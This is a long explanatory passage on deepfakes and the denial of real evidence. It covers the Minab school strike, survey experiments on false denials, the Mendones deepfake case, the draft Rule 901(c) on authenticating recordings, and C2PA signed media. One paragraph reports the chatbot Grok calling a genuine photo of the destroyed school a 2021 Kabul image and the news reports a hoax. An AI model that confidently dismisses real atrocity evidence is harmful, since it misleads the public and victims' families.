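The US government disputed who had hit the school. When a reporter asked President Trump in March whether the American military might be responsible, he said, "that was done by Iran" (Time, 2026). In late June he told reporters that there had been "missiles flying all over the place" and that he didn't think it was the United States.

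The public evidence points the other way. The New York Times (2026) verified a video, first uploaded by Iran's semiofficial Mehr News Agency, of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. Iran does not have Tomahawks. The video shows a hit on the base, not the school, so it doesn't establish on its own what hit the school. The satellite pictures help because they show at least eight separate impacts, which one stray Iranian missile could not have caused. Amnesty International also judged that the attackers had probably used a Tomahawk, partly from photographs of missile remnants. Those photographs are weaker evidence than the satellite pictures because Iranian state media published them.

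On March 11, *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. People briefed on the inquiry said the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified the building to the military's Central Command as a military target, according to the newspaper's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Two US officials described the same finding in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). These anonymous officials could be wrong, but they had little reason to invent a finding that embarrassed their own side, so their account is much stronger evidence than an Iranian official's accusation.

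A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from October that the Pentagon would withhold its own findings until after the November elections. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon found that flawed intelligence, outdated pictures and too much reliance on AI were to blame. Investigators had made a strong public case for American responsibility in less than two weeks, but more than seven months later the United States had still not officially admitted it.

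### How many people died

The number of dead remained uncertain for longer than the strike itself, and some of the counts cover different groups of people.

| Source of the count | When | Number of dead |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, through a Minab resident | February 28 | At least 108 bodies, thought to be an undercount |
| Iranian state media | March 1 | About 150 |
| Iranian officials in Geneva | March 16 | 168, all described as children |
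| Iranian officials | May | More than 175 children and teachers |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | By early July | 157 identified, including 123 children; total between 157 and 168 |
| Minab prosecutor's final count | By October | 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child |

The Geneva figure comes from CP24 (2026) and the May figure from Al-Monitor (2026). The others come from the Associated Press and Crust News. The claim of 168 dead children was almost certainly too high, since both later, more detailed counts include more than 30 adults. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils, although early reports described the victims as mostly girls.

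Airwars spent months matching names and identities in open sources. Its result is close to the prosecutor's, which is reassuring, though the two are not fully independent if some of those sources relied on Iranian authorities. A member of the UN mission had said in March that the mission had credible reports supporting Iran's toll, but that the inquiry was at an early stage.

An error of a dozen in the death toll doesn't cast doubt on the bombing, because explosions leave remains that are hard to identify, and officials round up or repeat old figures. The Iranian government also used the dead for propaganda. Iran's football team wore pins with the number 168, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". That was a good reason to check the number, but not to doubt the bombing, since a government can exploit a real atrocity as easily as an invented one.

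### Genuine pictures dismissed as fake

On March 3, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of workers digging rows of small graves in Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News found a user claiming it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. These accusations contradict each other, and fact-checkers later confirmed that the photograph was genuine.

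Another genuine picture, of the destruction at the school, appeared on the site of Spain's public broadcaster. X users asked Grok about it, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as showing a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, Grok repeated the mistake for hours and called the news reports a hoax. In 2025, DW found that Grok had made a similar error with an Associated Press (AP) photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza, which it identified as taken in Iraq in 2014. An AP photographer took the picture in Gaza City on July 26, 2025, as part of a set of 11.

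People had also called real pictures fake during the fighting of June 2025. The European Digital Media Observatory published an account, *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organization based in Canada. When Israel first struck Tehran on June 13, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old pictures with false captions but found none, because residents were posting so much genuine footage. Instead, some people wrongly said that a photograph of a corpse in the rubble in Tehran came from Syria. Later, many replies to a real video of a strike on a busy Tehran street, with cars flying into the air, dismissed it as AI-generated propaganda.

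Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old in Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. They took the garbled English embroidered on his blanket as proof, and he spent hours insisting that he was real. Garbled text was a useful clue to AI pictures for several years, but Alimardani and Rigot point out that misspelled English is common on cheap textiles sold where few buyers read English.

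People have also faked evidence that real pictures are fake. In April 2024, somebody took a genuine photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital and used AI to give him a third leg. The altered version then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, the Israeli analyst who tracked recycled footage from the Iran war, found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

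A well-made fake that exaggerates a real atrocity can also help people who deny it. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed protesters, and guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage. Three months later a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and claimed it showed those killings. BBC Verify and Full Fact debunked it. Alimardani and Rigot argue that the fake helped the Iranian government portray all documentation of the killings as foreign propaganda, though they don't show how many people this persuaded. The Human Rights Activists News Agency's 1,350-page list of named victims is much harder to dismiss as propaganda.

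People who call a picture fake are sometimes right to distrust whoever published it. In May 2025, a video showed Palestinians cheering as they waited for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a US- and Israeli-backed aid group. Many viewers called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the Pentagon picture, found no sign of AI. Alimardani and Rigot still regard the video as propaganda because it suggested that Palestinians welcomed the group, when in fact they were desperate for food, an argument the critics could have made without disputing the footage.

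### Experiments on false denials

Examples like these show that people falsely call real pictures fake, but not how many others believe these claims. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (*American Political Science Review*, published online in 2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from either a text report or a video, then saw a response that the researchers had written. In it, the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed his opponents to rally his supporters. The researchers compared these responses with an apology and with no response.

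Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, and they worked better than apologizing or staying silent. Support rose across partisan groups, not only among the politician's loyal supporters. However, the denials were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

The difference between text and video makes sense, because someone who reads about a scandal has to choose between the reporter's word and the politician's, while someone who has watched it can compare the denial with what she saw. But the participants answered before AI video generators were widely available, when convincing fake videos of politicians were still rare and difficult to make. A viewer in 2026 has much more reason to take such a denial seriously, so the finding about video is the most likely to be out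 of date. The dismissals of real footage from Tehran suggest that it holds less well now, at least among viewers who already distrust the source.

The experiments also measured support for politicians, which differs from belief that an event happened. A voter may accept that a scandal happened and still prefer the politician who denied it. A participant told about a stranger's scandal also has less at stake than an Iranian judging whether bombs are falling on civilians.

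### Warnings that make people doubt everything

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran two online experiments in which they warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning made participants more likely to say that whatever they watched was fake, including real footage, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

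*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false statements, but all three also made true statements seem less credible. The experiments used statements, not footage, so they are only indirect evidence about video.

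A fake can create doubt even when nobody has warned viewers about fakes. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. Viewers were more likely to end up unsure about the video than to be deceived by it, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. But the researchers did not assign uncertainty at random, so part of that link may come from other differences between viewers who felt unsure and those who didn't.

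General warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real videos, and a warning about a specific fake may not stop it from influencing viewers. In Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), participants watched a fake video of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when they judged the person, even if they had been warned that the video was fake and said they believed the warning.

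### Whether doubt does more harm than belief

Researchers disagree about whether to worry more that people will believe fakes or that they will doubt real evidence. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argued in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022) that false news makes up so little of what most people read that efforts to reduce belief in it can achieve very little. In their model, slightly increasing people's acceptance of reliable news would do more good. Alimardani and Rigot also stress the harm of doubt, which they say falls on witnesses and grieving families. Those more worried about false belief can point to hoaxes that stopped trains and sent armed police to people's homes. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (2025), Alimardani and Gregory warned that AI deception is improving faster than analysts' ability to detect it.

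Much of the disagreement comes down to how many of the clips people see are fake. Suppose a warning lowers belief in fake clips by *a* percentage points and belief in genuine ones by *b* points. If *f* is the share of clips that are fake, and both mistakes are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm when

*f* × *a* > (1 − *f*) × *b*, or equivalently *f* > *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The effects in this table are invented.

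| Fall in belief in fake clips | Fall in belief in genuine clips | The warning helps if the share of fakes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 points | 9% |
| 20 points | 5 points | 20% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 50% |

The last row is close to what Ternovski and colleagues found, which is that a warning makes people doubt real and fake videos alike. Such a warning would help only where most clips were fake. That could be true of anonymous clips in the first hours of a war, but it isn't true of an ordinary evening bulletin. A warning about anonymous clips alone would therefore do less damage than a general one about video.

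The two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Doubting a real video of a politician's gaffe does little harm. Doubting a real evacuation order can be fatal, and so can obeying a fake one that sends people toward the bombing. Residents of Tehran faced both risks in June 2025. Israel sent evacuation notices that were often vague or inaccurate, sometimes in the middle of the night during an internet blackout, while AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside the government's own. Alimardani and Rigot report that Iranians distrusted the Israeli warnings by default, which put them in more danger. They also write that many Iranians had assumed the government was inventing or exaggerating civilian deaths, until they saw the results of the strikes for themselves. That distrust came from decades of official lies, and better tools for detecting fakes would not have removed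 it.

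## Fabricated recordings in court: the Mendones case and a draft federal rule

An American court usually has months to decide whether a recording is real, while residents of Tehran had minutes to judge an evacuation notice. The court can also order people to hand over files, question them under oath and punish them for lying. But a party needs very little evidence that a recording is genuine to show it to a jury. That standard comes from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975, when a convincing forgery took skill and money.

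### How a court admits a recording

In law, *authentication* means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. Rule 901 sets a low bar for this in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is genuine. If the judge thinks a reasonable juror could, she lets the jury see the recording and decide how much to trust it, even if she is not convinced herself.

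One witness is often enough to authenticate a recording. A shopkeeper can testify that a video shows the robbery she saw, or a brother can say he recognizes the speaker's voice. A party can also point to distinctive details in the recording, or show that a security camera system produces accurate results.

For many other questions, such as whether an expert's methods are reliable, judges apply a stricter standard. The judge herself must find it more likely than not that the evidence qualifies. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a recording is genuine, but accepts that a sensible juror might put the chance at 60%. She should admit the recording under Rule 901 but exclude it under the stricter standard.

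A party may also document the *chain of custody*, the record of who held an item and when, from the phone or camera to the courtroom. A gap in the chain usually lowers the weight the jury gives the item but does not make it inadmissible. An unbroken chain does not rule out that the recorded scene was staged.

### The Mendones videos

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. The plaintiffs submitted videos that appeared to show a witness supporting them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, reproduces an NBC News report on the case and much of the judge's order in the papers for its May meeting.

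Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness in one video, Exhibit 6C, spoke in a disjointed monotone. The witness's face was fuzzy and showed no emotion, and every few seconds she twitched and repeated her expressions. Her accent, rhythm, gestures and word choice all differed from those in another exhibit, which the judge accepted as authentic. In the suspect videos, her mouth also did not match the speech. In a photograph that supposedly came from a Ring doorbell camera, a man appeared in color against a black-and-white background.

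She also had evidence from the file's metadata, which listed the camera as an iPhone 6 Plus, a 2014 model. But the plaintiffs' account of the video depended on features that only the iPhone 15 and newer models have.

Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits, and their explanation did not satisfy her. In September 2025 she found that two of the videos were deepfakes and dismissed the whole case, the heaviest penalty she could impose in the lawsuit. She wrote that she wanted to deter others as well as punish the plaintiffs. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI use without proving it. She refused in November.

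The dismissal did not settle whether the plaintiffs had a real grievance about their housing. People with a true complaint sometimes fake evidence for it, just as someone faked a video of the real bridge collapse in Jiangsu. A court can still reasonably dismiss such a case because it also has to protect later litigants.

### Whether the same clues would catch a better fake

Daniel Capra, the Fordham University law professor who drafts rules for the committee, called the Mendones video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". A good deepfake would lack most of the clues that exposed this one.

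| Clue or check | Could a more careful forger get past it? |
|---|---|
| Repeated expressions, flat voice, mismatched lips | Yes, by using a better generator |
| Differences from an authentic video of the same person | Yes, by giving the generator that video to imitate |
| A color figure on a black-and-white background | Yes, in a minute |
| Metadata that names the wrong phone | Yes, by editing it, though the forger has to know what it should say |
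| Questioning the witness in person | Only if the witness lies too |
| Examining the phone that supposedly made the video | With difficulty |

Some of the clues can also appear in genuine videos and mislead a judge. A nervous person reading from a script may speak in a monotone, and a poor connection can freeze a face or put the lips out of sync with the sound. Kolakowski's judgment was more reliable because she had the metadata and the authentic video as well as her own impressions.

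A court can best check a suspected fake video of a witness statement by calling the supposed speaker and asking whether she made it. This works less well for a recording of an event, because the person it shows has an obvious reason to deny it whether or not it is real.

Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose *Forbes* article the committee reprints, recommends examining the phone as well as the file. A genuine photograph sits in a camera roll among thousands of others, and the phone's records show when it appeared and which app created it. A threatening message that exists only as a screenshot, with no matching entry in the phone's message database or backups, is probably a forgery. Daniel admits that someone can photograph a fake on a monitor, and the phone will record it as an ordinary photograph, but an examiner can often find traces of the screen.

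Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits, but wrote that her court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyze them. She could dismiss the lawsuit without resolving those doubts only because the worst exhibits were such poor fakes.

### An innocent person indicted in Texas

A confidential informant in Texas gave federal investigators false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case without giving a reason on the public docket. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the informant's sentencing on January 21, 2026.

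Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that the informant used AI. The public record also doesn't show how the government learned of the fabrication. The committee found out about the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey.

A stricter version of Rule 901 would not have prevented the indictment. The rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries, and no opposing lawyer is present to object. Investigators would have had to catch the fabrication before they took it to the grand jury. They could have asked for the device that made the recordings, or looked for evidence that did not come from the informant. Informants often hope for money or a lighter sentence, so one may produce a damning recording whether or not the crime took place.

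Judges also decide urgent requests after hearing only one side. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with cheap software, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse to ask for a restraining order. "They will sign every single time," he said of the judges. Many would be right to sign because a real threat could end in a death, which is also why the police were right to go to the restaurant in Elyria. A prompt hearing with both sides would limit the harm if the message turned out to be fake.

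### When litigants call a recording fake

In most of the disputes that have reached American courts, unlike in Mendones, one side offers a recording and the other calls it a deepfake. The committee's papers describe several such disputes from early 2026.

| Case | The claim | What the court relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada | A man suing over a fight with casino security said that someone had inserted speech he never uttered. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. | A sworn statement from the police department's systems administrator, a forensic analyst's report, and the judge's own viewing | Claim rejected |
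| *United States v. Martinez*, California | A defendant said that wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the equipment. | The government's ability to show how the system made the recordings | Request denied, but he may argue the point to the jury |
| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia | A defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake. | A witness who knew the defendant's voice | Recording accepted after a hearing |

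The casino and the police won easily because they run recording systems and employ people who can vouch for them. Brinsa, a consultant, argues that courts will increasingly favor whoever has a record of a file's history. A tenant who filmed a flooded kitchen and then lost the phone would find it much harder to answer the same accusation.

Two state supreme courts have reached nearly opposite conclusions about what counts as support for a video's authenticity. In Iowa, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The police never found the device that had made the video and could not trace its digital history. The defense said the video might be a deepfake but offered no evidence of manipulation. The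 Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2026 and ruled that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video.

New York's highest court was more suspicious in a family case it decided in February, *Matter of M.S.* The videos appeared to show an adult abusing a child, and they showed furniture that really was in the room. The judges ruled four to three that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority reasoned that forgers usually start from pictures of real places, so matching details had become "a more suspect form of authentication". It also noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills.

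The majority was right about how forgers work. The picture of an enormous explosion at a US base in Iraq also started from a real photograph, and a forger who has a photograph of a bedroom can reproduce its furniture exactly. Matching furniture therefore does little to rule out a fake by someone who knows the room, though it does much more to rule out one by a stranger who has never seen it. The value of the match depends on who could have made a fake and whether they had a reason to.

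But the dissenting judges had a strong practical objection. Judge Madeline Singas asked what expert testimony the majority would now demand "whenever a litigant cries 'deepfake'", even if nothing supported the accusation. Judge Shirley Troutman asked how anyone could answer such a claim if circumstantial evidence no longer counted. People who film abuse rarely keep careful records for a court, and a victim who was asleep or very young cannot testify that the video shows what happened.

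### Raising doubts in front of the jury

A lawyer who fails to get a recording excluded can still try to make the jury distrust it. The defendant in Iowa did so at trial, without evidence. Mitchell, writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes another case in which the defense asked a government agent whether AI might have manipulated a video. The judge allowed the questions even though the defense lawyer could offer nothing to support the theory. Mitchell suggests that judges remind lawyers of their professional duty not to raise points with no basis in fact.

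Judges already have some power to stop unfounded claims that evidence is fake. In a 2019 case, a federal appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case. In 2021, a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defense after the defense lawyer called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

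Jurors who are told nothing about deepfakes may trust a recording too much, but a general warning may make them distrust every recording, as happened in the experiments on political videos. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, told Thomson Reuters that courts could make jurors "so skeptical of everything", but that without guidance some might examine videos using their own methods. An instruction about the particular recording and the evidence for and against it would probably do less harm than a general one about AI.

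### What federal judges reported

The committee wanted to know how often these disputes arise, so the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges in January 2026. It invited all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, and the judges of two specialized courts, and gave them about two weeks to respond. The Center received 931 responses, a rate of 45%.

Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges. If the judges who did not respond had similar experiences, about 33 judges in total would have seen a challenge.

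The researchers asked for details and could trace four cases. One was the Texas informant's. In another, a party submitted its expert report too late for the court to consider. A third concerned a zoomed-in clip, which is not really a deepfake. In the fourth, the researchers found no dispute about evidence on the docket, so the parties may have settled the question in conversation or at a hearing with no written record.

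These figures are counts of accusations, so they include false accusations against genuine recordings and miss fakes that fooled everybody. The judges could not report disputes that the parties settled before the judges heard about them, and the questions did not cover forged documents. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family and housing cases. According to Brinsa, a Virginia state judge told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images. Erica Yew, a California judge, says she knows of no central place where courts can report fake evidence, and she believes such evidence is much more common than public reports suggest.

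So the survey is good evidence that federal judges seldom had to rule on deepfakes in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't reliably measure how many fakes reached them. Its figures also predate the better video generators of 2026.

Judges also disagreed about how to handle a challenge. Of the 17 who described their practice, eight had required the challenger to make an initial showing before they looked into it, and nine had not. Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing. Many would accept minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, and many others a good argument. Only 3% of those who explained their answer would insist on an expert.

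Of the judges who had never seen a challenge, 55% wanted the rules amended, compared with only five of the 15 who had seen one. Those with experience may have found the existing rules adequate, but the difference could also be chance. Even if experience made no difference, five or fewer judges in a random group of 15 would support amendment about 8% of the time.

### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

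The committee has been working on deepfakes since 2023. (It is also considering a separate draft, Rule 707, on the reliability of evidence that everyone acknowledges an AI system produced.) Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the working text of a new Rule 901(c), which has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. Merely calling the item a deepfake is not enough.
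2. If the challenger does this, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The old low standard applies unless the challenger offers evidence that the recording is fake. In that case, a witness who recognizes a face or voice will not ordinarily be enough to get the recording admitted, because a good fake can fool people who know the speaker well.

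The disputed phone call in *Burnley* shows why. Suppose that the challenger's evidence has left the judge thinking there is a 40% chance that the recording is genuine. Then a relative says that she recognizes the voice. These figures are invented:

| Type of forgery the judge fears | Chance that the relative recognizes a genuine voice | Chance that she "recognizes" a forgery | Judge's new estimate that the call is genuine |
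|---|---|---|---|
| A human impersonator | 95% | 5% | 93% |
| A good AI clone | 95% | 80% | 44% |

The relative is equally honest and confident in both rows. Her testimony would easily meet the higher standard if the concern were an impersonator, but not if it were a good voice clone. In that case, the party offering the call would need other evidence, such as phone company records or the original file.

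In a memo of September 15, 2026, which Brinsa summarizes, Capra proposed listing facts that could support a challenge:

- missing or odd metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or signs of compression
- a copy offered without the original file
- gaps in the chain of custody that gave someone a chance to tamper
- glitches in the sound, or sound out of step with the picture
- known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item
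- independent evidence that contradicts the item

Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The last of the eight is usually the strongest. If a video shows a man in Denver at noon, but airline records and three colleagues put him in Boston, the judge has good reason to doubt the video without examining the footage.

Several of the others are weak on their own because they are common in genuine files. Messaging apps often compress videos and strip their metadata, and people lose phones. Knowing that someone uses AI tools will also become less informative as more people use them for ordinary work.

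The draft covers every kind of evidence, including newspapers and other items that courts normally accept without a witness. A challenger would have to give reasonable notice before trial. The court could allow exceptions, because the need for a challenge may arise only when the other side produces a video during the trial. The rule would not apply to someone who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake. If a recording satisfied the judge, the challenger could still dispute it before the jury.

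### Arguments for and against the draft

Capra supports the draft mainly because he thinks the present standard is too low once a challenger has produced real evidence of fakery. As he reads existing law, a party offering a video meets that standard if one witness recognizes the video, however good the evidence against it. He also thinks judges will become better than jurors at spotting deepfakes, because they see evidence in many trials. *Matter of M.S.* strengthened his case for the draft's first step, because he sees it as a sign that courts may start demanding proof of authenticity in response to unsupported accusations.

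Edward Cheng, a law professor, argues in an essay excerpted in the committee's papers that no new rule is necessary. He expects that if fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust recordings less and rely more on the person who presents them. Courts already let jurors weigh eyewitness identifications, which are less reliable than most people think, with the help of cross-examination and experts. His view is consistent with likelihood ratios, since a recording is weaker evidence of an event when it is more likely to exist even if the event didn't happen.

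Capra replies that jurors may be fooled for years before they adjust. He adds that if jurors trusted all videos less, they would discount genuine ones as much as fakes, when the point is to tell them apart. This is the better argument if judges can tell them apart. But the judge in Mendones said she lacked the means to do so for the less obvious exhibits. The draft rule would give her a standard to apply but no forensic budget, though it would at least make the parties bring her the evidence.

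The higher standard would also keep out some genuine recordings. If a judge correctly gave each of 100 challenged recordings a 40% chance of being genuine, she would exclude all of them, including the 40 real ones. That may be acceptable in a dispute over money, but it is more troubling when a criminal defendant offers a video as an alibi, because he does not have to prove his innocence. A video with a 40% chance of being genuine could well give a jury reasonable doubt, but under the draft rule the jury would not see it.

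The Iowa case raises a similar difficulty. In April, Capra wrote that the lower court there had handled the deepfake claim exactly as the draft would require, because the defendant had offered no evidence. But the police had neither the original device nor a digital history for the video, and Capra's September list includes both a missing original and gaps in custody. If a judge accepted those facts as enough for a challenge, the victim's recognition of her room and the defendant's tattoo might no longer suffice. Judges could avoid this by treating the listed items as factors and asking whether together they suggest fabrication.

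The draft covers only generative AI, which causes a different problem. The committee chose the narrower term partly so that ordinary sharpening of a security video would not trigger a challenge. But a challenger may be able to prove that a recording is false without knowing how it was made, as in the Texas case and the Pentagon hoax. Read literally, the draft would apply the higher standard to a video faked with AI and the lower one to an equally convincing video faked by hand. A rule covering fabrication by any means would avoid arguments over which tools were used.

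*Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum* about national security cases, proposes that judges hold a hearing well before trial and, beyond asking whether an item is more likely than not genuine, weigh its value as evidence against the harm it would do if it were fake. This resembles the railway's reasoning about the bridge in Lancaster, and it suits cases in which one recording could decide everything. But it gives judges a lot of discretion, and a recording that does great damage to one side's case often does so because it is true.

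### The Boston hearing

In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now because courts had faced few cases. It kept the draft ready in case that changed and arranged to hear from technical experts in the fall.

The panel spoke in Boston on October 15. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She added that each company uses its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. The panel also included Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who examined the Pentagon picture and is now at Dartmouth; V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University; James Horan of the US standards agency NIST; a forensic expert witness;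 and a member of the federal defenders' staff.

News coverage focused on the companies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) put their warning in its headline and mentioned the survey's 15 judges just below it. Anderson and Norder know the technology well, and admitting that their employers' products can fool a court does not flatter those employers. Both have also worked on labels that record a file's origin, so they may favor labels as a solution. Norder's statement is easier to test than Anderson's prediction because it describes the present.

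If they are right, the draft's first step would work worst against the best fakes. Someone accused because of a flawless fake recording would have no glitches to point out, and if she was home alone at the time, she might have no independent evidence either. She could swear that she never said the words, but it is unclear from the draft whether a sworn denial is enough. An innocent person could fail at the first step if it isn't, while any liar willing to risk a perjury charge could pass if it is. A sensible compromise would be to let a denial count when it is specific and sworn and the other side cannot produce the original file.

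The committee has still not approved the draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules because of worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. At the beginning of December 2026, Rule 901 had not changed. Capra had calculated that a proposal released after the May meeting could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2028. With a year's delay, the earliest date becomes December 2029, more than four years after the Mendones ruling.

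### Louisiana and England

Louisiana's legislature passed Act 250 in 2025 without waiting for the federal committee. The act requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it to a court. Lawyers who offer false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing it can be punished for contempt and face professional discipline if they knew, or should have known, that it was false or manipulated.

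This gives the first check to someone who can question the client in private and ask for the phone. A lawyer might well have stopped the Mendones videos, since anyone who watched them could see the problems. The law does much less about fakes that would fool a lawyer even after diligent questioning. It also doesn't impose this duty on people who represent themselves, as many do in family and housing disputes.

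England and Wales make it easier to demand proof that a recording is authentic in civil cases. Under Rule 32.19 of their Civil Procedure Rules, a party who receives a document, which can be a recording, from the other side is treated as admitting that it is authentic unless he serves a notice requiring the other side to prove it at trial. He needs no evidence of forgery, but he must serve the notice by the deadline for witness statements or within seven days of receiving the document, whichever is later.

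An English litigant can therefore use one notice to make the other side prove that a recording is genuine, without first giving a reason to doubt it. The draft American rule would forbid this. In England the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, so a baseless demand can be expensive. Americans usually pay their own lawyers whatever the result, which makes a baseless deepfake claim cheaper and strengthens the case for requiring the challenger to present some evidence first.

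## Cameras that sign their pictures: the C2PA standard

A litigant could prove much more easily that a recording is genuine if the phone had digitally signed the file when recording it. Some cameras and phones now do this with pictures. Most of them use C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group that writes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The records are known publicly as *Content Credentials*. According to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, the group's steering committee includes Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

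### Hashes and signatures

C2PA records depend on two cryptographic tools. The first is the hash, the code that war crimes investigators use to show that a saved file has not changed. SHA-256, one of the hashing methods the standard allows, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that starts with d7a8fbb3. With a period added at the end, the code starts with ef537f25. The full code is 64 characters long, even for a feature film, and there are so many possible codes that in practice no two different photographs share one.

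A hash alone does not stop a forger, because he can alter a picture and calculate a new hash. The second tool, the *digital signature*, uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signer combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and other people check it with the public key.

The standard allows several signature methods, including RSA. In this simplified RSA example, the hash is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33.

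- To sign, the camera calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- To check, anyone can calculate 16³ = 4,096 and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

If a forger alters the picture and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. To make a signature that gives 5, he needs the private key. With numbers this small, he could work out the key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. The standard requires RSA keys at least 2,048 bits long, which means numbers of more than 600 digits that nobody is known to be able to factor.

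### How a camera builds a record

C2PA (2026), the standard's technical specification, describes what happens when someone takes a picture with a camera that supports it:

1. The camera writes several *assertions*, which are statements about the picture, such as the camera model, the location and a small preview image.
2. One assertion contains a hash of the picture, which ties the record to the file.
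3. The camera lists all the assertions in a *claim*, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It adds a *certificate*, in which a certification authority vouches for whoever holds the key.
6. If it is online, it asks an independent *time-stamping authority* to sign a statement that the signature existed at that moment.
7. It embeds the whole package, called a *manifest*, in the picture file.

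A forger who wants to alter the picture has to defeat each layer in turn.

| What the forger does | What the checking software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The picture does not match the hash in the record. |
| Also replaces that hash | The assertion does not match its own hash in the claim. |
| Also corrects the claim | The signature does not match the claim. |
| Also signs the claim with his own key | The signature is correct, but no trusted authority vouches for the key. |

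The last check depends on C2PA's *trust list* of certification authorities. To get a certificate from one of them, a manufacturer must show that its product meets C2PA's security requirements, and the certificate records the level of security the product reached. C2PA (2025) compares this with the system that lets a web browser recognize a bank's real site. Checking software may also accept authorities from other lists, so one program may trust a picture that another does not.

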